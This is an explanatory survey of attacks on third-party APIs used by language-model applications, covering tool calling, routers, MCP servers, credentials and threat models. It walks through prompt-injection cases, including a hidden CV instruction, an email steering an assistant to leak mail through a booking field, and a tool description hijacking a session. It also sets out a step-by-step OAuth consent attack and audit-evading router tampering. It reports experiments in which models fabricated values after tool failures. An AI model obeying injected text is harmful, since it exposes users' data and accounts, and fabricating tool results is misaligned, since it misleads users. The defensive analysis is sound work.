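# Attacks on third-party APIs used by large language model applications: threat models and documented cases

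## How language model applications call outside APIs

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a flight, read a mailbox or check the weather. Developers add those abilities by writing an LLM application, a program that sends text to the model and acts on what comes back. Most of these applications depend on services that other companies run, which they reach through application programming interfaces (APIs), agreed formats for exchanging requests and replies between programs.

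The model API is the interface through which an application gets the model's replies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models this way. A tool API is an outside service, such as weather, email or a database, that the application can call when the model outputs a request for it. Both are third-party APIs because an outside party runs them, and attackers have exploited both. Attackers can falsify what a service returns, trick the model into requesting unwanted actions, steal credentials for the service, or run a dishonest intermediary between the application and the service.

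### A weather question, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks a travel assistant whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides what happens next into five steps. Argo-proxy's *Getting Started with Tool Calls (Function Calling)*, the manual of a proxy program that also supports Anthropic and Gemini models, describes the same division of labour, so the pattern is not unique to OpenAI.

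First, the application sends the model API a request containing the developer's instructions, the traveller's question and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a sentence or two on when to use it, and a schema for its arguments. The request also includes the application's API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and usually determines which account is billed.

Second, the model returns a tool call instead of an answer. This is a structured request, a tool name with arguments, in JSON (a plain-text format of named fields):

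```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_17",
 "name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Lisbon\", \"date\": \"2026-12-06\"}"}
```

At this point nobody has contacted a weather service, and the model has no means of doing so. The third step belongs to the application. It matches the name `get_forecast` to a piece of its own code, adds the weather service's API key from its own storage, and sends the request. The key appears nowhere in the tool call, and the model never needs to see it. The weather service replies:

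```json
{"city": "Lisbon", "date": "2026-12-06",
 "high_c": 16, "conditions": "rain"}
```

Fourth, the application sends the model API a second request, which repeats the tool descriptions, the question and the tool call, and adds the forecast, labelled with the same `call_id`. Fifth, the model writes a sentence telling the traveller to pack an umbrella. If the model instead returns another tool call, the loop repeats for as long as the task requires.

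Since the application executes every call, its code is the last place where a developer can refuse one. One easy check is OpenAI's "strict" setting, which makes the arguments fit the schema, though a well-formed city name can still be the wrong city. The guide also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that their code already knows, such as the order number for a refund. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also improves security because a manipulated model can get fewer values wrong.

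The table below shows the data sent on each leg. It includes a router, which receives model requests and forwards them to one or more model providers, though many applications don't use one.

| Leg | What travels | Who can read it | Who can change it before it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to application | Question | Application's operator | Traveller only |
| Application to model API | Instructions, tool descriptions, question, model API key | Router, model provider | Application's operator, router |
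| Model API to application | Tool call | Model provider, router, application's operator | Model provider, router |
| Application to weather API | City, date, weather API key | Weather service | Application's operator |
| Weather API to application | Forecast | Weather service, application's operator | Weather service |
| Application to model API, second request | Everything in the first request, plus the tool call and forecast | Router, model provider | Application's operator, router |
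| Model API to traveller, through the application | Answer | Everyone on the path | Model provider, router, application's operator |

*Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues, 2024) traced the same path for weather, Wikipedia and news services. It pointed out that LLM platforms had no way to verify whether someone had tampered with an API's response. None of the five steps provides one. The application can check that the temperature it receives for Lisbon is a number, but not that it is correct.

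### What encryption protects

Transport layer security (TLS), the encryption used by web addresses that begin with "https", protects each network connection separately. Someone intercepting traffic between the application and the weather service cannot read the data or change it without being detected. The protection ends when the receiving software decrypts the data. The weather service has to read the city to look up a forecast, and the model provider has to read the whole prompt to run the model.

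TLS also lets the application confirm which server it has reached. This helps against impostors, but not against a dishonest employee at the real weather service or an intruder on its machines. A false forecast from either would still arrive unaltered, over a properly encrypted connection, from the right address.

A router sits in the middle of what the developer may think of as one connection. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the client's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. Even when both sessions are secure, the router holds the prompt, tool descriptions, tool calls and results as plain text.

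### Instructions and data in one stream

The forecast reaches the model as more text in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. OpenAI (2025) published the format it used to train its gpt-oss models. In the weather example published with it, the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's question, the model's tool call and the weather result follow one another in a single run of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Special markers show where each message begins and give its role. Providers of hosted models do much the same formatting, but developers do not see it. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, the system inserts tool descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions at the top.

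When instructions conflict, the model is trained to rank them by role: system first, then developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. A forecast returned by a weather API therefore has the lowest priority. An ordinary weather program keeps code and data separate, so it displays the forecast without following any instructions in it. A language model processes instructions and the forecast in the same way, so whether it keeps them separate depends on how well its training works on that particular text.

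This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Instead of "rain", the `conditions` field in the example could contain a sentence telling the assistant to recommend a certain hotel or look up the traveller's calendar. If the model complies, the resulting tool call has exactly the same format as a legitimate one, so the application cannot tell from the JSON what prompted it.

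### Plugins, Actions and MCP servers

The travel assistant's developer wrote by hand the code that connects it to the weather API. Platforms have also offered several ready-made ways to connect applications to APIs, which differ mainly in whose computer makes the call.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, and companies including Expedia, Instacart and Kayak built them, according to Gizmodo. Users could no longer start new conversations with plugins from March 19, 2024, and could continue existing ones until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

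Their successors were Actions, which belong to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the creator supplies a specification that lists the service's address, its operations and their parameters, and then chooses whether ChatGPT identifies itself with an API key, through a user's login, or not at all. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* gives "None" as the default. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* state that the calls come from OpenAI's own network addresses, so OpenAI's servers have the same role as the travel assistant in the example above. Creators can also mark an operation as consequential, which makes ChatGPT ask the user for approval every time. If they leave the mark out, operations that use the web's GET method, which normally only fetches data, count as inconsequential, and users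 may choose "Always allow". That default is sensible for fetching a weather report, but less suitable when the data is private or the request itself carries information to an outsider.

OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, with a standard date of December 11, 2026. Their replacement is called a plugin, but it is different from the 2023 product of that name, and Actions do not transfer to it automatically. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes the new plugin as a package of written instructions, called skills, with an optional MCP server for connecting to outside systems.

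An MCP server is a program that offers tools to LLM applications through the Model Context Protocol, often by calling other APIs itself. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 as an open standard, so that a service needs one connector instead of one for every AI product. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe its parts in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The host is the application the user sees. Inside it, a client exchanges messages with one or more servers. A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host starts it like any other program. A remote server runs on the network and is as exposed as an ordinary website. Zhou and colleagues found that about 41% of the live remote servers they identified offered tools without authentication.

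With MCP, the travel assistant would send a `tools/call` message naming `get_forecast` to the server, which would hold the weather key and contact the weather service. This saves the developer work but adds a party that can read the request and alter the reply. The server also supplies the tool descriptions, so the developer no longer controls them, and they enter the model's input before the traveller has asked anything. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, warns against treating an MCP deployment as a simple exchange between a user and an application. The arrangement is now common. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in its release announcement that the main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

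### Routers

Plugins, Actions and MCP connect applications to tools, while routers, also called gateways, relays or proxies, pass requests between an application and the models it uses. An application can use a router and several MCP servers at once.

Xie and colleagues describe how a router handles a request. The application sends the request with a gateway key issued by the router's operator. The router checks the key, picks a model provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the reply and records the usage. An application can switch to a router by changing one address, with no other modification.

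Routers are attractive because one endpoint covers many providers, the router can balance load or fall back to another account when one fails, and billing is in one place. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, also list lower prices, convenient payment and access to models that providers do not offer in a user's region. The packaged version of New API, a free template for setting up a router, has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

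A developer who uses a router has to trust its operator. Wu and colleagues note that the operator can change instructions, substitute another model or edit the response, and that the customer usually cannot see what the router sent upstream. Routers also make legitimate changes, such as converting between providers' formats, reusing stored answers and switching to a fallback model that the customer has agreed to, so a reply that differs from the provider's own is weak evidence of cheating. If several intermediaries handled the request, the customer may not be able to tell which one caused the difference.

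### Where credentials sit, and what they open

Every call in the weather example except the traveller's own needed a credential, which a developer can store in several places. The simplest is the application's code, but anyone who gets a copy of the code also gets the key. Keeping the key on a server, separate from the code, is safer. Local MCP servers read their credentials from the "environment", the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. On a personal computer, these settings often come from a plain-text configuration file. Routers hold pools of provider credentials, so a break-in there can expose far more than one customer's key.

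The model's context, meaning all the text it receives with a request, is a poor place for a secret. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to handle user API keys in custom actions*, the creator of a custom GPT asked users to type their API keys into the conversation and told the model to pass them on to a service. This did not work, but if it had, each key would have become part of the conversation text, which the application resends to the model API with every request and which the model might repeat in an answer or a tool call.

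The type of credential determines what a thief gains. An API key typically identifies an account and often allows everything that account can do, although some providers let the owner restrict it. It commonly works until someone revokes it. The provider bills the account for any use of the key, so someone who steals a model API key can use the model at the owner's expense. If the stolen key is for a gateway, the charges go to the owner's account with the router instead.

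An OAuth token lets an application act on a user's account within stated permissions, without the user's password. OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes how ChatGPT gets a token for an MCP server:

1. ChatGPT asks the server which authorization server, the service that handles logins, it relies on.
2. When the user first invokes a tool, ChatGPT sends them there to log in and consent to specific permissions, called scopes, such as reading files but not changing them.
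3. The authorization server returns a short code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token. ChatGPT must also present a one-time secret that it committed to at the start, so an eavesdropper who catches the code alone cannot redeem it.
4. ChatGPT attaches the token to each later request, and the MCP server checks who issued it, whom it is for, whether it has expired and which scopes it covers.

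A thief who steals an access token can take the actions it permits on one user's account, at one service, for a limited time. The harm is usually stolen data or unwanted actions, not usage charges. However, many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who steals that too may keep access for much longer. A service cannot tell from an API key or an ordinary access token alone who is presenting it.

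The protocol's rules cover only part of the chain. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a server that implements it must reject tokens meant for anyone else and must not forward the user's token to another service. The travel assistant's MCP server, for example, must not send the token it receives to the weather company. The rules do not settle how the MCP server should prove to the next API that it is acting for a particular user, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), an engineer's blog post, reports that companies currently improvise this step. One easy answer is for the server to use a single powerful key for every user. That poses little problem with a weather service, but with a mailbox or a customer database, only the server's own code then prevents one user's request from reaching another user's records.

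## Threat models: who can attack, and from where

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can see and change, and what they want. It also makes the designers' assumptions explicit. For example, an MCP server that uses one powerful key for every user is safe only if its code never mixes those users up and nobody else obtains the key.

This section uses an assistant that reads and sends a user's email, manages a calendar and books restaurants, because the weather assistant has too little to steal to illustrate most attacks. The assistant calls its model through a router, using a gateway key. It holds an OAuth token for the mailbox and calendar, and books tables through an MCP server that another company runs.

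### The framework for ChatGPT plugins

In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner developed an early systematic threat model for LLM applications that use third-party APIs, based on the original ChatGPT plugins. They considered three parties: plugin developers, who ran the plugins on their own servers; the platform (OpenAI), which reviewed plugins and carried nearly all messages to and from them; and users, who installed plugins and typed prompts. They assumed no trust between these parties and examined how each could use its capabilities to attack the others. They also assumed that an outsider could take over any party and act in its place.

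They grouped the resulting attacks by who attacks whom and for what purpose. A plugin can harvest a user's data, take over the user's accounts, mislead the user or refuse service. It can also hijack the platform's session by putting instructions in its own description or replies. The platform can attack a plugin by keeping requests meant for it or by copying its data through "ghost requests" that no user made. Plugins can attack each other by "squatting", which means imitating another plugin's name or function to attract its requests.

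The researchers checked this list against 268 plugins from OpenAI's store in June and July 2023. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, contained an instruction to always reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. This did little harm, but it showed that a tool's description could control a conversation that had nothing to do with the tool.

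The researchers counted 35 plugins with features that could be used to harvest user data and 27 with features that could help someone take over an account. They mounted no attacks, and they noted that bugs or poor practice could explain what they found. PDF Exporter, for example, turned conversations into PDF files, so it had to receive the conversation, which in their test included a server password typed earlier. A threat model can show that such a leak is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not how often anyone exploits it, because threat modeling doesn't involve observing attackers.

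OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk, as well as the platform. Part of that disagreement is about whose losses count, so more data on plugins would not fully settle it.

### Seven positions

In 2023, ChatGPT had no independent router between the application and the model, because OpenAI ran both. Routers and MCP servers have since given attackers more places to attack from. The seven positions below cover the connections described so far.

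A malicious API operator sees the arguments of every call and any credential sent with it. The operator also writes the description of each argument, so it can ask for the user's whole question when a few keywords would do. It can put anything in its replies. If the platform loads tool descriptions from the operator's own server, the operator can change them after a reviewer has approved them. The motive may be personal data, sales or access to the user's other accounts. The application has wrongly assumed that the service behaves as described.

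A malicious operator can also use MCP to reach addresses inside a client's own network. To find out how users log in, an MCP client fetches web addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply an internal one. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes another computer send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about the internal addresses where cloud companies give credentials to the machines they host. A client running on such a machine can reach those addresses, although outsiders cannot.

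An intruder who breaks into an honest company's API can read and alter the same traffic. The intruder can also exploit customers' trust in the company and may obtain a database of tokens that users granted years ago. Vetting the company before connecting offers little protection, because an honest company's API can still return replies that an intruder has altered. However, the company's staff are on the user's side and can evict the intruder, revoke tokens and warn customers, so the access may not last. It may also cover only some of the company's systems.

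An outsider can attack without breaking into anything. Anyone can send an email, write a restaurant review or publish a web page, and an uncompromised mail, review or search API will return that text unchanged. The attack exploits the assumption that text from a trustworthy service is safe for the model to read. The outsider cannot see the conversation and has to guess which tools the assistant has. The usual aim is to get the model to take an action or send private data somewhere the outsider can read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve it.

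Another tool in the same session receives only what the model writes into its arguments, but its description and replies enter the shared context, so they can influence what the model writes and which tools it calls. When Iqbal and colleagues asked ChatGPT for shoes from Amazon and told it not to use any third-party service, it called a plugin named Lexi Shopper, whose description mentioned Amazon. An attacker who controls a tool might be after another tool's customers, data or permissions. The attacker might try to obtain a state handle, an identifier that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server issues to keep track of something like a shopping cart. The model passes the handle back to the server as an ordinary tool argument, so it can read the handle and may repeat it. MCP therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Developers of applications that combine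 tools freely often assume that each tool works in isolation.

The router receives more of the conversation than any single tool does, including every email the model reads. It does not receive the mailbox token, which the application sends directly to the mail provider. A malicious router can alter both requests and replies, and the application treats the reply it receives as the model's own. Xie and colleagues add that the router can limit its changes to conversations where a chosen keyword or tool name appears, so an auditor who sends a few test requests finds nothing wrong. Liu (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, had earlier built a research proxy to try such attacks on four public agent frameworks. The attacker may want credentials or, when the application is a coding assistant that runs commands, control of the developer's computer.

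An attacker with a leaked API key can call the service directly, without going through the conversation, because the service accepts the key as proof that the caller is the application. With a model API key, the attacker can run up the owner's bill and may be able to read files stored in the account, but cannot read or change the user's conversation with the assistant. A key for a tool API can be much more dangerous, because it may give access to the same customer records that the application uses.

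The last position is on the OAuth registration or consent flow, where an attacker exploits the process by which a user grants access. Model Context Protocol describes a version that affects MCP servers placed in front of another company's API. Four conditions have to hold: the server identifies itself to the other company with one fixed ID for all its clients, it lets new clients register themselves, the company uses a browser cookie to remember that the user has approved the ID, and the server does not ask for the user's consent to each client separately. The attack then runs as follows:

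1. The user connects normally through the MCP server and approves access, and the company sets its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving the attacker's own return address, and sends the user a link that starts a login for that client.
3. The user clicks. The company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the company's API as the user.

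The attacker sees none of the user's data until the final step. The one-time secret that protects a code from eavesdroppers does not help, because the attacker's client started the login and holds the secret. The user's browser and the company both treat an old approval as covering the new client. No language model takes part, so making the model more resistant to manipulation would not help. The MCP server can prevent the attack by asking the user about each client before it contacts the other company. The Model Context Protocol deprecated this form of self-registration in July 2026 but kept it for backward compatibility, and servers that support it can still be vulnerable.

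### The confused deputy

Model Context Protocol classifies the consent attack as a confused deputy problem. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, an essay about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, which allowed the write.

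A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an attacker who lacks that authority induces to act on their behalf. The attacker never obtains the authority, and the program need not contain malicious code. Using a stolen key is not a confused deputy attack, because the thief holds the authority directly. Nor is sending a false weather forecast to an assistant that merely repeats it, because the assistant uses no special authority. When a model chooses the right recipient for an email but a router changes the recipient, the deputy is the application, which sends the message with the user's token.

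Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns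 whether untrusted input can influence trusted data.

David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such barrier between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix. Training and labelling can make an attack less likely, but some risk remains, so David C recommends planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The article also endorses a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's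 level.

Hardy's solution still helps with part of this problem. For a given task, the application could give the model a capability to reply to only one address, so a planted instruction to write elsewhere would fail. The model could still include private information in that reply. A strict version of the privilege rule would block many useful tasks, because they require a stranger's text to influence a privileged action. For example, if the user asks the assistant to find a time that suits whoever wrote this morning, the stranger's email has to affect the calendar.

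### False data, injected instructions and altered replies

API attacks can cause three different problems, which writers often treat as one. The first is false data, which the model processes correctly. For example, a calendar service might report that Tuesday is free when it is not. The second is an injected instruction, which the model follows even though it should have treated the text only as data. The third is tampering, in which an intermediary changes the model's correct reply after the model produces it.

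Injected instructions, false data and tampering by a router need different defences. A model that never followed instructions in tool results would stop injection, but it could still book the wrong date because of false calendar data, and a router could still rewrite its tool calls. If the model provider signed every reply and the application checked the signature, the application would detect the router's changes. Signatures would not stop injection or false data, because the provider would be signing the model's real answer to bad input. Comparing the calendar with a second source would catch some false data, but it would not stop a router from changing the recipient of an email.

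A harder case is an uncompromised search API that returns a page written by an attacker. For example, a user asks the assistant to book a table, and the page falsely states that the restaurant now requires guests to email a copy of their passport to a certain address. The API has returned the page accurately, so a signature from the search company would only confirm that the attacker's text arrived intact. The false statement contains no command addressed to an AI system, but it still leads the assistant to take an action, and it might fool a careful human assistant too.

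It helps to ask separately who wrote the text, whether the service delivered it faithfully, and whether the model treated it as fact or as an instruction. Here an outsider wrote the text, the API delivered it faithfully, and the model treated it as fact, so the attack is false data from an outsider. If the page had told AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails, the attack would have been an injected instruction, also from an outsider. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a sufficiently persuasive lie works much like an instruction. The application can refuse to send passport copies to unfamiliar addresses in either case, without first classifying the attack.

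### Where the surveys draw their lines

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes content in an API's response. Their threat model doesn't specify who makes the edit, which could be a dishonest API operator, an intruder or a router passing on the application's second request. That detail isn't needed for their experiments, which measure whether the edit affects the answer, but a developer needs it to choose defences. For example, replacing a dishonest weather company would not stop a dishonest router from editing responses.

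Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, focuses much more on the attacker. Chu distinguishes six kinds of actor (developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor and environment) and describes each attack by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Chu also divides the system into seven layers. A planted email belongs to the tool execution layer because it arrives in a tool's output, while a malicious MCP server belongs to the ecosystem layer because someone installed it. The two attacks need different remedies, even if both end with the assistant sending the same unwanted message. Someone who has merely found an API key online does not fit neatly into any of the six actor classes.

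Chu offers a proof that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers' inputs do not overlap, which is doubtful for tools. A malicious tool description comes from the ecosystem layer, but it enters the model's context alongside tool results, so a filter that reads the whole context could catch an attack in either one. Chu also traces every tool-layer attack in the survey to "principal trust inversion", meaning that applications treat tool results as authoritative although they should have the least authority. This explains injected instructions well but is less convincing for false data, since an assistant has to rely on an outside source for information such as tomorrow's weather.

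*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the mechanism that makes them work. It treats malicious instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output as one mechanism, and puts manipulation of the tool interface itself in a separate class. It also distinguishes where the attacker inserts something from what later activates it, which matters when a planted email sits unread for a month. The review excludes attacks whose only effect is a bad text answer. It would therefore exclude a false forecast that produces bad packing advice, which is what Zhao and colleagues test, but could include one that causes the assistant to cancel a trip.

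Other reviews use broader categories. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) places compromised APIs and plugins under supply-chain weaknesses, alongside tampered models and software libraries. Web developers will recognise this category, but it does not distinguish attacks by an API's operator from attacks by an intruder. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) groups threats by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, then considers which kinds of application they affect.

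Truong-Le and colleagues surveyed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks, the largest share of them on tools, MCP and the actions agents take. In another survey, Chu, working alone, assigned 116 papers to layers. Both totals reflect what researchers and others chose to publish, which may differ a great deal from what attackers do.

### The email assistant under attack

The table below applies the seven positions to the email assistant. Confidentiality means private information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data and actions are what the user authorised, and availability means the service works when needed. Cost has its own column because an attacker with a stolen model key can run up a large bill without exposing or changing any of the user's data.

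| Attacker | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the booking service | Learns names, dates and anything else the model includes | False bookings; instructions hidden in replies | Refuses or delays bookings | Inflated prices |
| Intruder at the mail provider | Reads stored mail, perhaps for many users | Forges, alters or deletes messages | Locks or wipes the mailbox | Recovery costs |
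| Outsider who sends an email | Gets other mail if the model forwards it | Unwanted replies or calendar changes | Clutters the inbox or misdirects the assistant | Extra model use on long messages |
| Another tool in the session | Gets mail text that the model copies into its arguments | Diverts requests or changes details passed to other tools | Keeps requests from the right tool | Purchases from a service the user did not choose |
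| Router | Reads all mail and events sent to the model | Changes an email's recipient after the model has answered | Drops or delays replies | Overcharges, or supplies a cheaper model |
| Holder of the leaked gateway key | Usually nothing from the mailbox | Usually no effect on the user's mail | Uses up the quota | Model use billed to the owner |
| Attacker on the consent flow | Reads whatever the token permits | Sends or edits whatever the token permits | Deletes events, if permitted | Usually little |

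The entries depend on the assistant's permissions. If the developer removed its permission to send email, an outsider's message could no longer make it forward the inbox by email. The router would still read every message the model reads, and an intruder at the mail provider would be unaffected. Asking the user to confirm each outgoing email would also catch many changed recipients, as long as the confirmation screen shows the address the application is about to use. The router could also have altered an address taken from the model's written summary.

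Attackers can also combine positions. An attacker who can only send the user an email cannot read the mailbox directly. But an attacker who also runs the restaurant-booking service could use the email to instruct the model to include recent messages in the "special requests" field of a booking. The assistant would then deliver those messages to the attacker without using its permission to send mail.

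## Experiments with falsified API responses

The operator of a weather service can return any forecast, but the damage depends on what the model and the application do with it. Researchers have studied this by altering responses and recording the result. In most experiments, they change the data that a tool returns, so the model could notice the change. In others, they change the model's own reply on its way back to the application, after the model can no longer check it.

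### Edited weather, encyclopedia and news data

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini questions from two public collections, and edited the responses from the weather, Wikipedia and news services before the models read them. The models are now dated, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The edits followed fixed rules. For a deletion, the researchers removed the location or temperature from a weather report, the dates from a Wikipedia article, or the names of people, organisations and places from a news story. For a substitution, they replaced the true value with a false one, such as "Sydney" for the location or "Taishan" for a person's name. For an insertion, they added words to the original value, for example by putting "not" before a date or "and Taishan" after a name. The table gives the attack success rates the researchers calculated, in percent.

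| Altered data | Model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: location | GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.1 | 57.2 | 90.7 |
| Weather: location | Gemini | 91.3 | 73.5 | 90.1 |
| Weather: temperature | GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.7 | 60.3 | 91.8 |
| Weather: temperature | Gemini | 100.0 | 73.3 | 92.3 |
| Wikipedia: dates | GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6 | 30.1 | 73.6 |
| Wikipedia: dates | Gemini | 55.8 | 33.7 | 63.8 |
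| News: names | GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.0 | 11.8 | 84.4 |
| News: names | Gemini | 80.7 | 8.2 | 70.0 |

Insertion had the lowest rate in every row. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planting malicious content is harder than removing true content. The rate may be lower partly because their insertions left the right answer in place. A model that reads a news story set in "London and Melbourne" can still answer "London".

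The paper offers three explanations for why some attacks failed. First, a model may reject a claim that contradicts its training. For example, when an edited article said midlife crises occur at ages "1 to 60", the model still answered 40 to 60. Second, better reasoning may help a model disregard inconsistent data, so inserting a random extra temperature might fail where changing a temperature by a few degrees would succeed. Third, the attack was imprecise because the software that picked out names and dates could miss the important words in a long response. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment compared only two models and did not vary knowledge and reasoning separately.

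The weather results also don't support the paper's statement that substitution generally worked better than deletion. Deletion had the higher rate in four of the six weather comparisons, counting the two in which the researchers altered both location and temperature.

### What the success rates measure

The substitution figures are too high. A substitution works fully when the true value disappears from the answer and the false one appears. Zhao and colleagues scored these effects separately, as a deletion rate D and an insertion rate I, and reported their harmonic mean, 2DI / (D + I), rather than the share of answers showing both.

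The published rate is the harmonic mean of D and I, not the share of trials in which both things happened. For Wikipedia dates and GPT-3.5-turbo, D was 87.8% and I was 63.3%. The false date therefore appeared in 63.3% of the answers, and the complete attack worked in at least 51.1% and at most 63.3% of them, but the formula gives 73.6%. A harmonic mean is never lower than the smaller of the two rates, so the published figure always equals or exceeds the attack's highest possible success rate. The gap is small for weather, where the two rates were close, but large for news and Gemini, where the published rate was 70.0% and the highest possible rate was 57.8%.

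When an attacker deletes data from an API response, the model may still behave correctly. Suppose the travel assistant receives a weather report with no temperature and tells the traveller that the service supplied none. The traveller has lost a forecast, but the assistant has made no mistake. If it makes up a temperature instead, the traveller may act on it. The paper's definition of a successful deletion is ambiguous about the honest answer. One sentence requires that the model fail to identify or correct the omission, which would exclude that answer, but another refers to information that the model fails to "recall or compensate for", which would include it. The paper doesn't report how often the model acknowledged the omission and how often it made up data, so its 93.1% could describe a fairly harmless failure or a serious one.

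A model cannot infer tomorrow's temperature from a report that omits it. Without a second source, the model can still tell the user what is missing and hold off on any action that depends on it. Because the application's request specifies a city, the application can also reject a report that names no city or the wrong one, such as Sydney instead of Lisbon.

### When data goes missing

Later experiments count the honest answer as correct. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a fictional company's internal tool could supply, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the tool and returned nothing usable on every attempt. They classed a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied, passed on unusable content as the answer, or blamed a restriction that did not exist.

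With an ordinary operator's prompt, 14.1% of the 688 answers in the main analysis were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled the failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were dishonest when it returned an "ok" status with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. An attacker who deletes a field has no reason to add an error status, so the rates for "ok" responses are the relevant ones. The closest equivalents to a deletion attack are a tool response without the requested field, which led to dishonest answers in 14.0% of cases, and one with no data at all, which did so in 8.1%.

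Sethi and colleagues reduced the dishonest share to 0.87% by making the model write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), another benchmark, reports that a structured rule for describing the available evidence lowered the rate of fabricated details from 28.3% to 0.8%. Both tests consist of cases in which the model could not get the data it needed, so they provide little evidence of how often the same rules would make a model reject good data. The rules also offer no protection against a false value that looks normal.

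Removing part of the data can mislead an agent more effectively than removing all of it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on 30 multi-step tasks while introducing faults into files, databases and web services. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the system denied access, 15.3% ended that way, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

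In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, every task had another way to reach the right answer, but the agents rarely looked for it. In 91% of the runs with truncated or garbled data, they repeated the affected call at most once. The experiments simulated breakdowns rather than attacks, but an attack could give the model the same text. An attacker who wanted a travel assistant to overlook a rival's hotel would probably have more success shortening the list of hotels than emptying it.

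### Whether stronger models notice false data

A plausible false value is harder to detect than a gap. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false results from a web search, from a second language model that summarised documents, and from a program that ran code. They measured the adoption rate, which is how often false content that a model received appeared in its final answer. With plausible errors, such as naming the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one, the average adoption rate was 68.0% for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. Models adopted cruder errors less often, but they still accepted absurd claims from search results, such as that the German chancellor is "11", in 12.6% of cases.

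Because a model often has to rely on a tool, Yang and colleagues separately examined questions that it had answered correctly without one. With false search results, models no longer gave the right answer in 56.4% of those cases. For example, all 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

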